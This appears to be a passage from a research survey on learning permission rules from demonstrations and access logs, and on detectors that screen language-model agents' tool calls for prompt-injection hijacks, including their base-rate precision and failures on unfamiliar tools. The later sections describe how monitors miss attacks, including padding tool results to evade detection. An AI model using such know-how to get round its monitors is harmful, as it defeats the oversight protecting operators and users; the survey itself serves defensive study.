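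Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold can be hard to choose and that performance depends on it quite strongly. For a robot described by 18 measurements, they assumed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained agent were forbidden and set the threshold to match, which amounts to assuming that π is about 0.2 in that pool. So although PUCL avoids the SCAR assumption, it still needs something like a guess at the class prior. Peng and Billard think such a setting is generally unavoidable, because infinitely many constraints fit the same demonstrations.

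### How accurately PUCL recovers constraints

The method had to recover a different hidden constraint in each of four simulated environments.

| Environment | Hidden constraint | Demonstrations | Threshold d_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm in two dimensions | Avoid an obstacle made of two ellipses | 4 | 0.12 |
| Robot arm in three dimensions | Avoid tall cylinders | 10 | 0.03 |
| Speed of the arm | Stay below lower speed limits in two of three directions | 30 | 0.01 |
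| Two-legged "cheetah" robot | Don't go back past a certain point | 30 | 2.6 |

Peng and Billard compared PUCL with the neural method of Anwar and colleagues. In all but the speed task, they also compared it with an ordinary classifier trained with all the agent's states marked as forbidden, and with a variant of PUCL that fits a Gaussian mixture to the demonstrations and marks the agent's least likely states. They measured accuracy by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true forbidden regions divided by the area that the two cover together. A perfect match has an IoU of 1.

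In the speed task, PUCL had an IoU of 0.87, compared with 0.77 for the neural method. The arm broke the true limit in 3.5% of its steps with PUCL and 28.1% with the neural method. PUCL also beat the other methods on both measures in the two obstacle tasks. Violations there fell almost to zero, but its IoU in three dimensions was only about 0.46. On the cheetah robot, it had the highest IoU and the second-lowest violation rate.

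The conditions in these tests favored the argument from forgone rewards. In the obstacle tasks, for instance, the demonstrator was a trained agent that knew the true constraint, whereas an employee might not know a rule or might follow one that doesn't exist.

In their other 2024 paper, Peng and Billard do assume SCAR. They train a classifier to distinguish demonstrated states from the agent's, then lower its cutoff as Elkan and Noto did. The right cutoff depends on the label frequency, which they tune by hand instead of estimating. SCAR is plausible in one of their tasks, which rewards a robot for running in a wide circle while two walls keep it in a narrower strip.

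This variant beat the neural method on the circle and on an obstacle task, and did about equally well on an ant-shaped robot that had to stay away from a wall. It also stores between a fifth and a half of the states it marks as forbidden in each round. Without this memory, its accuracy on the obstacle task kept rising and falling. The neural method, which has no memory, learned most of the obstacle by round 18, lost part of it by round 26, and let the agent run into the forbidden area by round 30.

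Peng and Billard also reran an earlier cheetah experiment in which the neural method had appeared better than an ordinary classifier. The two methods had learned nearly equally accurate constraints, and the difference in reward came mainly from how the agents were trained to obey them. An assistant's performance under a learned permission rule is therefore an unreliable measure of the rule's accuracy.

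### When the operator has the wrong goal in mind

Under this argument, any unexplained loss of reward counts as evidence of a rule. On the three-column grid, the detour around the central cell takes two extra steps. A demonstrator who is allowed to enter that cell, but dislikes it enough to walk three extra steps to avoid it, would make the same detour as one who is forbidden to enter it. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the general problem, which is that various combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Methods in this field therefore generally assume that the reward is known.

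Tasks with different stakes can help separate a preference from a rule. If going around the central cell took ten extra steps, a demonstrator who only mildly disliked the cell would walk through it. If staff check the caller's identity even when dozens of customers are waiting, a rule is a better explanation than a preference for being careful.

Recent methods still depend on a stated goal. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses a cost function that sums the squared distances between successive positions, which favors short, smooth paths. If a demonstrator took a longer path to get a better view, a method with this cost function could wrongly infer that there was an obstacle.

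In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn from the demonstrations how the robot moves, then make small random changes to the demonstrated actions and predict the results. If they predict that a changed sequence would get a higher reward than the original, they treat it as a likely violation. This avoids running an agent that might cause real violations.

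In four simulated mazes, this gave an average IoU of 0.707, compared with 0.425 for a method that also received recordings of possibly unsafe behavior. Every method had to mark the top-scoring 15% of each maze as unsafe, so the evaluation measured how well the methods located the forbidden region but not how well they estimated its size. On five simulated robots, the new method led to 35% to 97% fewer violations than the same competitor.

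Zhang and colleagues prove that if a demonstration is the best possible permitted trajectory, any alternative with a higher reward must break a rule. They don't expect real demonstrations to meet this condition exactly, so they use the predicted gain in reward only as an approximate guide. They list the need for a known reward as a limitation of the method, although they consider an unknown reward in an appendix.

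Even with the right reward, the learned constraint may differ from the rule the demonstrators followed. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), these methods recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a careful driver never approaches a wall too fast to stop, so the learned constraint would rule out that approach as well as the crash. The constraint therefore depends on the car's brakes as well as on the wall, and one learned from one car may be wrong for another. For the support assistant, the learned rule might forbid starting a batch of payments that can't be canceled, when the policy forbids only one payment in the batch. If the software later allowed cancellation, the learned rule would be too strict.

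### When the demonstrator didn't know, or followed a habit

If nobody told staff that the software can refund several orders at once, they will issue refunds one by one, and the absence of batch refunds will look like evidence that they are forbidden. More demonstrations may not correct the error. Suppose an operator considers it equally likely that batch refunds are permitted or forbidden, and thinks there is a 20% chance that none of the staff know about them. Suppose also that staff who knew about batch refunds would have used them at least once if they were permitted. The chance of seeing none is then 100% if they are forbidden and 20% if they are permitted, so seeing none raises the probability that they are forbidden to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%. Six hundred sessions would give the same answer as six, because staff who don't know about batch refunds won't use them in any session.

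If each employee instead had an independent 20% chance of not knowing about a permitted shortcut, the probability that six employees all passed it up for that reason would be about 1 in 16,000. An operator should therefore ask how staff learned the job before counting their sessions as independent evidence.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes demonstrators who are slightly mistaken about the goal. If their behavior fits a reward close to the true one, the reward learned from them transfers to new settings about as well as their own behavior would. The result concerns learned rewards, not constraints, and it covers small errors about the goal. An employee who understands the goal perfectly may still pass up a much better way of reaching it because they have never heard of batch refunds.

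A demonstrator's habits affect the two methods differently. If the grid's demonstrator always takes the top row, although the bottom row is permitted and equally short, Chou and colleagues' method infers nothing about the bottom row, because that route is no shorter than the one taken. The likelihood method wrongly infers that the bottom row is forbidden. If only the central cell were forbidden, the chance of ten top routes in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so forbidding the bottom row as well fits the demonstrations far better. With the stopping threshold that Scobee and Sastry used in their experiments, the method would forbid part of the bottom row after a single demonstration.

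Both methods go wrong when demonstrators habitually take an unnecessary step. If staff always open the customer's profile first, a refund takes four calls when three would do. Chou and colleagues' method would label the three-call session as certainly forbidden, even with the tolerance from the driving experiment, because three is well below 90% of four.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level and searches for the least restrictive constraint that meets it. This helps when there are too few demonstrations, but is less likely to help when all the staff share a habit, because more demonstrations make the habit look more like a rule.

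### Whether this reaches language-model agents

The constraint-inference experiments described here used grids, walking volunteers, simulated driving and robots. None tested a language-model agent such as the support assistant.

*Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) uses demonstrations to help an agent complete its task, but does not infer from them what the agent must not do. It selects recorded trajectories to show the agent as examples. Compared with always showing the same trajectory, this improved reliability over repeated runs by 20.8 points and robustness to variations of a task by 23.2 points.

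Agents need help with unstated rules. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated requests that left out some requirement, such as a privacy limit or the need to avoid a catastrophic mistake. An agent could discover the requirement by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the requests. The test did not include demonstrations, so it doesn't show whether watching staff would have helped.

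Several parts of PUCL would be hard to apply to customer support. The operator would have to write a reward that captures what staff are trying to achieve, not just speed. The assistant would have to search for violations that increase this reward, which requires a test system where refunds move no real money. The operator would also need a distance measure that gives more weight to a missing identity check than to unusual wording.

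The forgone-reward argument is easier to apply by hand. The operator can list the steps that staff take in every session even though the software doesn't require them, and ask a supervisor which ones the policy requires. If the supervisor says the identity check is mandatory and opening the customer's profile is only a habit, the operator no longer has to guess what the staff wanted or knew.

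## Screening the tool calls of agents with models of past behavior

Companies learned permissions from records of use before they had AI agents. Their computer systems check employees' requests against access rules, which can accumulate over the years until nobody knows what they all allow. Access-control mining is the search for a shorter, clearer set of rules that would have granted the requests in a log. As with demonstrations, a request that doesn't appear in the log may still be allowed.

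### Mining access rules from logs

In attribute-based access control, rules refer to attributes, such as an employee's job or a record's department, instead of naming individuals. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, by Zhongyuan Xu and Scott Stoller (2014), presents an algorithm for learning such rules from access logs. The algorithm turns a granted request into a narrow rule, loosens the rule to cover more of the log, and then merges and simplifies the resulting rules. It favors short rules and penalizes rules that grant requests the log doesn't contain.

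Suppose a company has 100 support employees, 10 of them trainees. The log shows that 72 employees have issued refunds, none of them trainees. At least three policies fit this log:

| Who may issue refunds | Conditions in the policy | Employees allowed without a refund in the log |
|---|---|---|
| The 72 employees, listed by name | 72 | 0 |
| Support employees who are not trainees | 2 | 18 |
| All support employees | 1 | 28 |

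In a simplified version of the score, a policy's score is its number of conditions plus a weight w for each extra employee it allows, and the algorithm picks the policy with the lowest score. If w is below 0.1, it picks the broadest policy, which lets trainees issue refunds. Between 0.1 and about 3.9, it excludes the trainees. Above that, it picks the list of names, which excludes 18 regular employees who may not have had a refund to issue. All three policies fit the log, so someone has to choose w.

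Real logs contain only a fraction of the possible requests. In *Mining ABAC Rules from Sparse Logs* (2018), Carlos Cotrini, Thilo Weghorn and David Basin showed that earlier methods learn overly permissive rules from such logs, and that the usual quality measures don't detect them. One of these measures, confidence, is the share of the requests covered by a rule that the log shows as granted. The rule for all support employees has a confidence of 72%, which may look acceptable. Cotrini and colleagues proposed a measure called reliability, which also depends on narrower versions of the rule that still cover a significant number of requests. If 10 employees count as significant, the rule's reliability is zero, because none of the trainees issued a refund.

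The Rhapsody algorithm keeps a rule only if it covers enough requests, is reliable enough and has no shorter equivalent. On logs from Amazon and a university computer lab, it generalized better than competing methods and produced smaller rules. But if a rule that lets trainees issue refunds has a reliability of zero, the company may bar trainees from issuing refunds, or it may just never have assigned them any.

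Cloud providers offer similar tools. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer can draft a policy from up to 90 days of an account's recorded activity, and Google Cloud's IAM recommender suggests removing permissions that an account hasn't used. An administrator then decides whether to apply the proposal. The record can be too short to include rare but necessary tasks. If a program performs such a task about once a year, at unpredictable times, there is a 78% chance that a 90-day log doesn't contain it.

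### Detectors built from normal agent sessions

An agent's log consists of traces, each of which lists the tool calls (requests to outside software) that the agent made in one session, along with their inputs and often their results. Researchers mostly want to use traces to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. A hijacked agent may use only its usual tools, so a list of approved tools is not enough to stop it.

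*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from normal traces in two stages. It first sorts the tools into levels by the order in which the agent calls them, and uses the levels to split each trace into short units. For an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, one unit might consist of looking up symptom keywords, getting a recommended department and fetching that department's checklist. A language model then summarizes similar units into a rule with conditions, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a session if it contains a new kind of unit, or if a language model judges that a familiar unit doesn't meet its conditions.

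The model that writes these rules is prompted to keep conditions that appear in most examples and remove outliers. A rule can therefore omit a rare but legitimate reason for an action, even though the normal traces contained it.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) describes Praetor, which checks each tool call before it runs. Praetor uses an automaton, a map of states and the moves allowed between them. A state consists of the latest tool and up to three tools before it. A support agent might be allowed to send an email after reading a ticket and writing a summary, but not straight after reading the ticket. Each move also limits the call's inputs. Numbers must lie within the range observed in normal traces plus a 5% margin, most text must be close in meaning to text in those traces, and sensitive inputs such as file paths must exactly match an observed value.

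Praetor discards any state with fewer than three recorded moves out of it, to keep the automaton reliable. If one normal session in 200 takes an unusual but permitted route, there is about a 68% chance that the route appears fewer than three times in 400 traces, and the firewall would then block it.

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) represents a whole session as a graph, with steps as points and the order, delegation and flow of data between them as links. Two neural networks turn the graph into a list of numbers, one using what each step does and the other using how the steps connect. Skynet groups normal sessions into 150 clusters and flags a new session if it lies too far from every cluster center. With one center instead of 150, it caught 66% of anomalies rather than 95%, because normal sessions can differ greatly from one another.

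All three systems learn from normal sessions, but attack information still entered two of them:

| | Normal sessions used | Use of attack information | Attacks or anomalies missed | Normal sessions or tasks disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Traces from a clinic agent and a purchasing agent, from a collection of 1,300 each | None in learning the rules | 4% (clinic), 7% (purchasing) | 3% (clinic), 7% (purchasing) |
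| Praetor | 400 customer-service traces, with separate automata for other jobs | Results on attacks supported the choice of context length | 2% on structured jobs, 9% and 13% on open-ended ones | 2% |
| Skynet | 4,494 workflows from simulated household, science and shopping tasks | Artificial violations modeled on known kinds of attack and failure | 11% | 0.9% |

The TraceAegis figures are for the version that uses the DeepSeek-V3 language model. The paper doesn't state how many normal traces were used to build the rules, but its results imply that the test included 300 from each agent. Half of the abnormal traces were new, malicious sequences of calls. The rest followed a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 of the new sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones. In a trial at a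 technology company, it caught 132 of 140 attacks that altered the sequence of calls, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many normal sessions it flagged there.

Praetor trains only on normal behavior, but attack data can still enter such a system through the choice of context length, the number of earlier tools its automaton tracks. With a context of one tool, 100% of a set of targeted attacks succeeded, and with two, 45% did. With three, none succeeded on structured jobs. Increasing the context to four tools raised the share of normal tasks that failed from 2.0% to 3.2%, and five raised it to 7.1%. An operator without attack examples would see only that a longer context makes more normal tasks fail, and might choose one that is too short.

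In the customer-service test of Praetor, 42% of attempts to steal data over several steps failed because the final tool never appeared in the normal traces. A simple list of approved tools would have stopped those attempts too.

Skynet is trained with artificial violations, made by altering normal sessions. Each one breaks a single regularity, for instance by giving a step to the wrong agent or extending a series of retries, and training pushes the altered session away from the original. The training data contains no real attacks, but the designers chose these regularities because known attacks and failures break them. Without the artificial violations, Skynet caught 91% of anomalies instead of 95% and flagged slightly more of the normal sessions.

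The test data make Skynet's results hard to interpret. All normal sessions came from one collection and all anomalies from three others, so a detector could do well by recognizing where a session came from. Skynet and an older detector, GUARDIAN, both caught every anomaly from two of the three collections. On the third, Skynet caught 83% and GUARDIAN 18%. Zhang and colleagues also retested TraceAegis, which missed 42% of all anomalies. But they gave every detector the same graphs as input, which may not suit a method that depends on the content of calls.

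*Agent-Sentry* (2026) also considers where each input came from when it compares a session with past ones. It records whether a value came from the user's request or from something the agent retrieved, and whether the retrieved source was trusted. This could help when the sequence of calls looks normal. For example, a support assistant might refund $40 to an account number taken from the order record, or to one found in the text of an email. The tool and the amount are the same, but the second refund deserves suspicion.

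### What happens when hijacks are rare

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audits eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Praetor and Skynet. In test sets that mixed normal and abnormal sessions, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the sessions, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful hijacks are probably much rarer in live service, which changes how far an operator can trust an alert.

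Suppose a detector catches 80% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 20% of the others. In a test with 500 of each, it raises 400 true alerts and 100 false ones, so 80% of its alerts are correct. Now suppose that 1,000 live sessions include 20 hijacks:

| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Not hijacked | 980 | 196 | 784 |
| Total | 1,000 | 212 | 788 |

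Only 16 of the 212 alerts are correct, so the detector's precision, with hijacked sessions as the positive class, is 7.5%. For half the alerts to be correct, the detector would have to flag no more than 1.6% of normal sessions while still catching 80% of hijacks. With the current detector, precision would fall to 0.4% if only one session in 1,000 were hijacked.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the same effect on their own detectors. They trained ordinary two-class classifiers on the labeled sessions in AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 artificial sessions, 5,536 of which contain an attack that redirected the agent. One detector was a logistic regression that used how often the agent called each tool, plus general features such as session length. Its AUC was 0.879. At a threshold set to catch 80% of the training attacks, it caught 77% of the test attacks and flagged 19% of the other test sessions.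 If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every true one.

The classifier's precision also depends on the kind of normal traffic. It flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the same 2% hijack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. An operator whose staff handle many unusual requests can therefore expect a higher rate of false alerts than a benchmark measures.

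We can apply the same arithmetic to the published systems. In the clinic test, where half the traces were abnormal, 97% of TraceAegis's alerts were correct. With the same error rates and a 2% hijack rate, 37% of its alerts would be correct. For Skynet, 67% would be correct because it flagged so few normal sessions, but only if its false-alarm rate held on live traffic.

These figures are for whole sessions, and checking every call can produce many more false alarms. If the check wrongly blocks 1% of permitted calls, independently of one another, a normal session of 20 calls has an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. Abbasi and colleagues scored sessions after they had ended, so a false alert would take up some of an analyst's time, whereas a false alert from a check that runs before each call can prevent a customer from getting a refund.

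### Tools the detector has never seen

Agents gain and lose tools over time. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of test calls that use a tool found in the normal training sessions. To isolate the effect of lower coverage, they hid the names of some familiar tools in the AgentDrift test and changed nothing else.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False alarms, all familiar | False alarms, none familiar |
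|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behavior only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General behavior and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The ranking of the detectors reverses completely as the tools go from all familiar to all unfamiliar. The sequence network, which processes the tool calls in order, goes from the best detector at ranking sessions to the worst. The rankings cross when roughly half the calls use familiar tools. An operator who picked the best detector in a standard test could therefore have the worst one after a major software change.

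The cause was that the network represents every unfamiliar tool with the same "unknown" symbol, which never appeared in training, so the network never learned how to handle it. Abbasi and colleagues fixed most of this problem by replacing a random fifth of the tool names with the symbol during training. The retrained network's AUROC was 0.943 when all tools were familiar and 0.794 when none were, and its false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

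Thresholds can also fail when a detector is used in a new field of work. Abbasi and colleagues tested another detector, which converted the text of each step into numbers with a general language encoder and so could represent tool names absent from its training data. When they left one whole field, such as banking or coding, out of training, the detector still ranked sessions well. But with its old threshold, it caught only 35% of the attacks in banking and flagged up to 11% of harmless sessions in other fields, compared with 0.1% in the original test.

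### Moving to another benchmark

The next test used AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real language-model agents. Every detector trained on AgentDrift ranked these runs no better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same kinds of detector reached AUROCs from 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo runs, so the task was learnable.

The detector that scored 0.996 did so well because it used the words in each session. Five fixed attack phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the normal ones. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" occurs in 74% of normal training sessions and 5% of attacked ones. Such patterns come from how the researchers made the data, so a classifier that learns them can't use them on another benchmark.

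Attackers may also control the cues a detector uses. Several of the AgentDrift detectors relied on the length of tool results, which tended to be shorter in attacked sessions. Adding 1,200 characters to the result that carried the attacker's instructions reduced the logistic regression's detection rate from 77% to 3% and the sequence network's to zero. Abbasi and colleagues didn't check whether agents would still follow the instructions in the longer result.

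A monitor trained on neither benchmark did much better. AlignmentCheck, released by Meta, prompts a language model with the user's request and the agent's actions to judge whether the latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The prompt leaves out the results of tool calls, so the attacker's text never reaches the model. With Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so this score may be somewhat too high.

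Despite good ranking, the monitor's alerts were unreliable. Its own yes-or-no decisions flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17% of normal ones, which gives a precision of 9.6% when 2% of sessions are hijacked. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead of Llama, precision rose to 32% on AgentDojo but was only 5% on AgentDrift.

### Which findings apply to one-class detectors

Abbasi and colleagues trained no detector on normal sessions alone, but their results on rare attacks also apply to detectors trained that way, because precision depends only on the share of hijacked sessions and the two error rates. A conformal threshold that limits false alarms to 5% of normal sessions can still leave precision low. Among 1,000 sessions with 20 hijacks, it would allow about 49 false alarms, and precision would then be only 29% even if the detector caught every hijack.

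Unfamiliar tools should cause trouble for one-class detectors too, since a network trained on normal sessions can have untrained inputs in the same way. Praetor's response is at least predictable, because its automaton has no transition to a tool missing from the normal traces and so blocks every such call until someone updates it. Hiding tool names during training might reduce false alarms in a one-class network, but it could also teach the network to accept unfamiliar tools, some of which the company may want to forbid. The exact point where the rankings cross is less likely to carry over, because it depends on the particular models and data.

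A one-class detector's failure to transfer between benchmarks would probably take a different form. The detector can overfit to one source of normal sessions and then flag harmless sessions from another, as the activation detectors described earlier did with new kinds of harmless text. It can't memorize attack phrases, because it never sees any in training. An operator can refit it on local sessions without collecting attacks, but someone still has to establish that those sessions were acceptable.

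### Whether past use can grant permission

A log of completed calls is evidence about what a company permits, because software limits and supervisors stop at least some forbidden calls. But only someone with authority can grant permission, and that person can allow an action that nobody has taken or forbid one that happens every day.

If the company lowers its refund limit from $50 to $30, a detector fitted to last month's sessions will still accept $45 refunds because they look normal. Even before the change, the limits that Praetor learns would not match the policy. If the largest refund in the normal traces is $50, the 5% margin lets the firewall accept $52.50. And if staff have been waiving a fee for years without approval, the detector would learn that waiving it is normal.

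*NOMOS* (2026) uses past behavior to test rules from a written policy. The system turns the policy into checks on tool calls, then replays recorded runs of airline, retail and telecom agents to see which calls the checks would have refused. If a check refuses many calls in runs that completed their task, it may be faulty. But *NOMOS* cautions that a successful run can contain a call that the policy doesn't permit, so the refusal may have been right.

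In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts work, based on the user's request and the tools' documentation. This avoids treating past behavior as permission, but users can ask for more than they have the authority to approve. For example, a customer may clearly request a $300 refund that the company's policy forbids.

The main reply to the objection is that a learned model can propose rules and leave the decision to a person. Praetor, for example, accepts new behavior only after a human operator approves it. When the operator approves a call that the firewall blocked, the call joins a queue, and the next update adds it to the automaton.

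The strength of this reply depends on what the person reviews. An automaton that Dang built from 500 customer-service traces has 620 moves, so checking each for one minute would take over ten hours. Skynet's boundary consists of distances from 150 points in an abstract space, which a supervisor can't read as rules. Mined access rules are easier to review, particularly if the tool also lists what each rule would allow beyond the log. For the rule that all support employees may issue refunds, the list would contain 18 regular employees and 10 trainees, and a manager could see at once whether the trainees should be allowed to issue refunds.

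The reviewer also needs the authority to set the rule. A support agent who approves a blocked $60 refund because the customer seems honest has not changed the company's limit, but updating the model to treat the approval as normal would change it in practice. The operator can prevent this by letting a call run only if a written rule permits it, and by using the learned model only to hold unusual calls for review.
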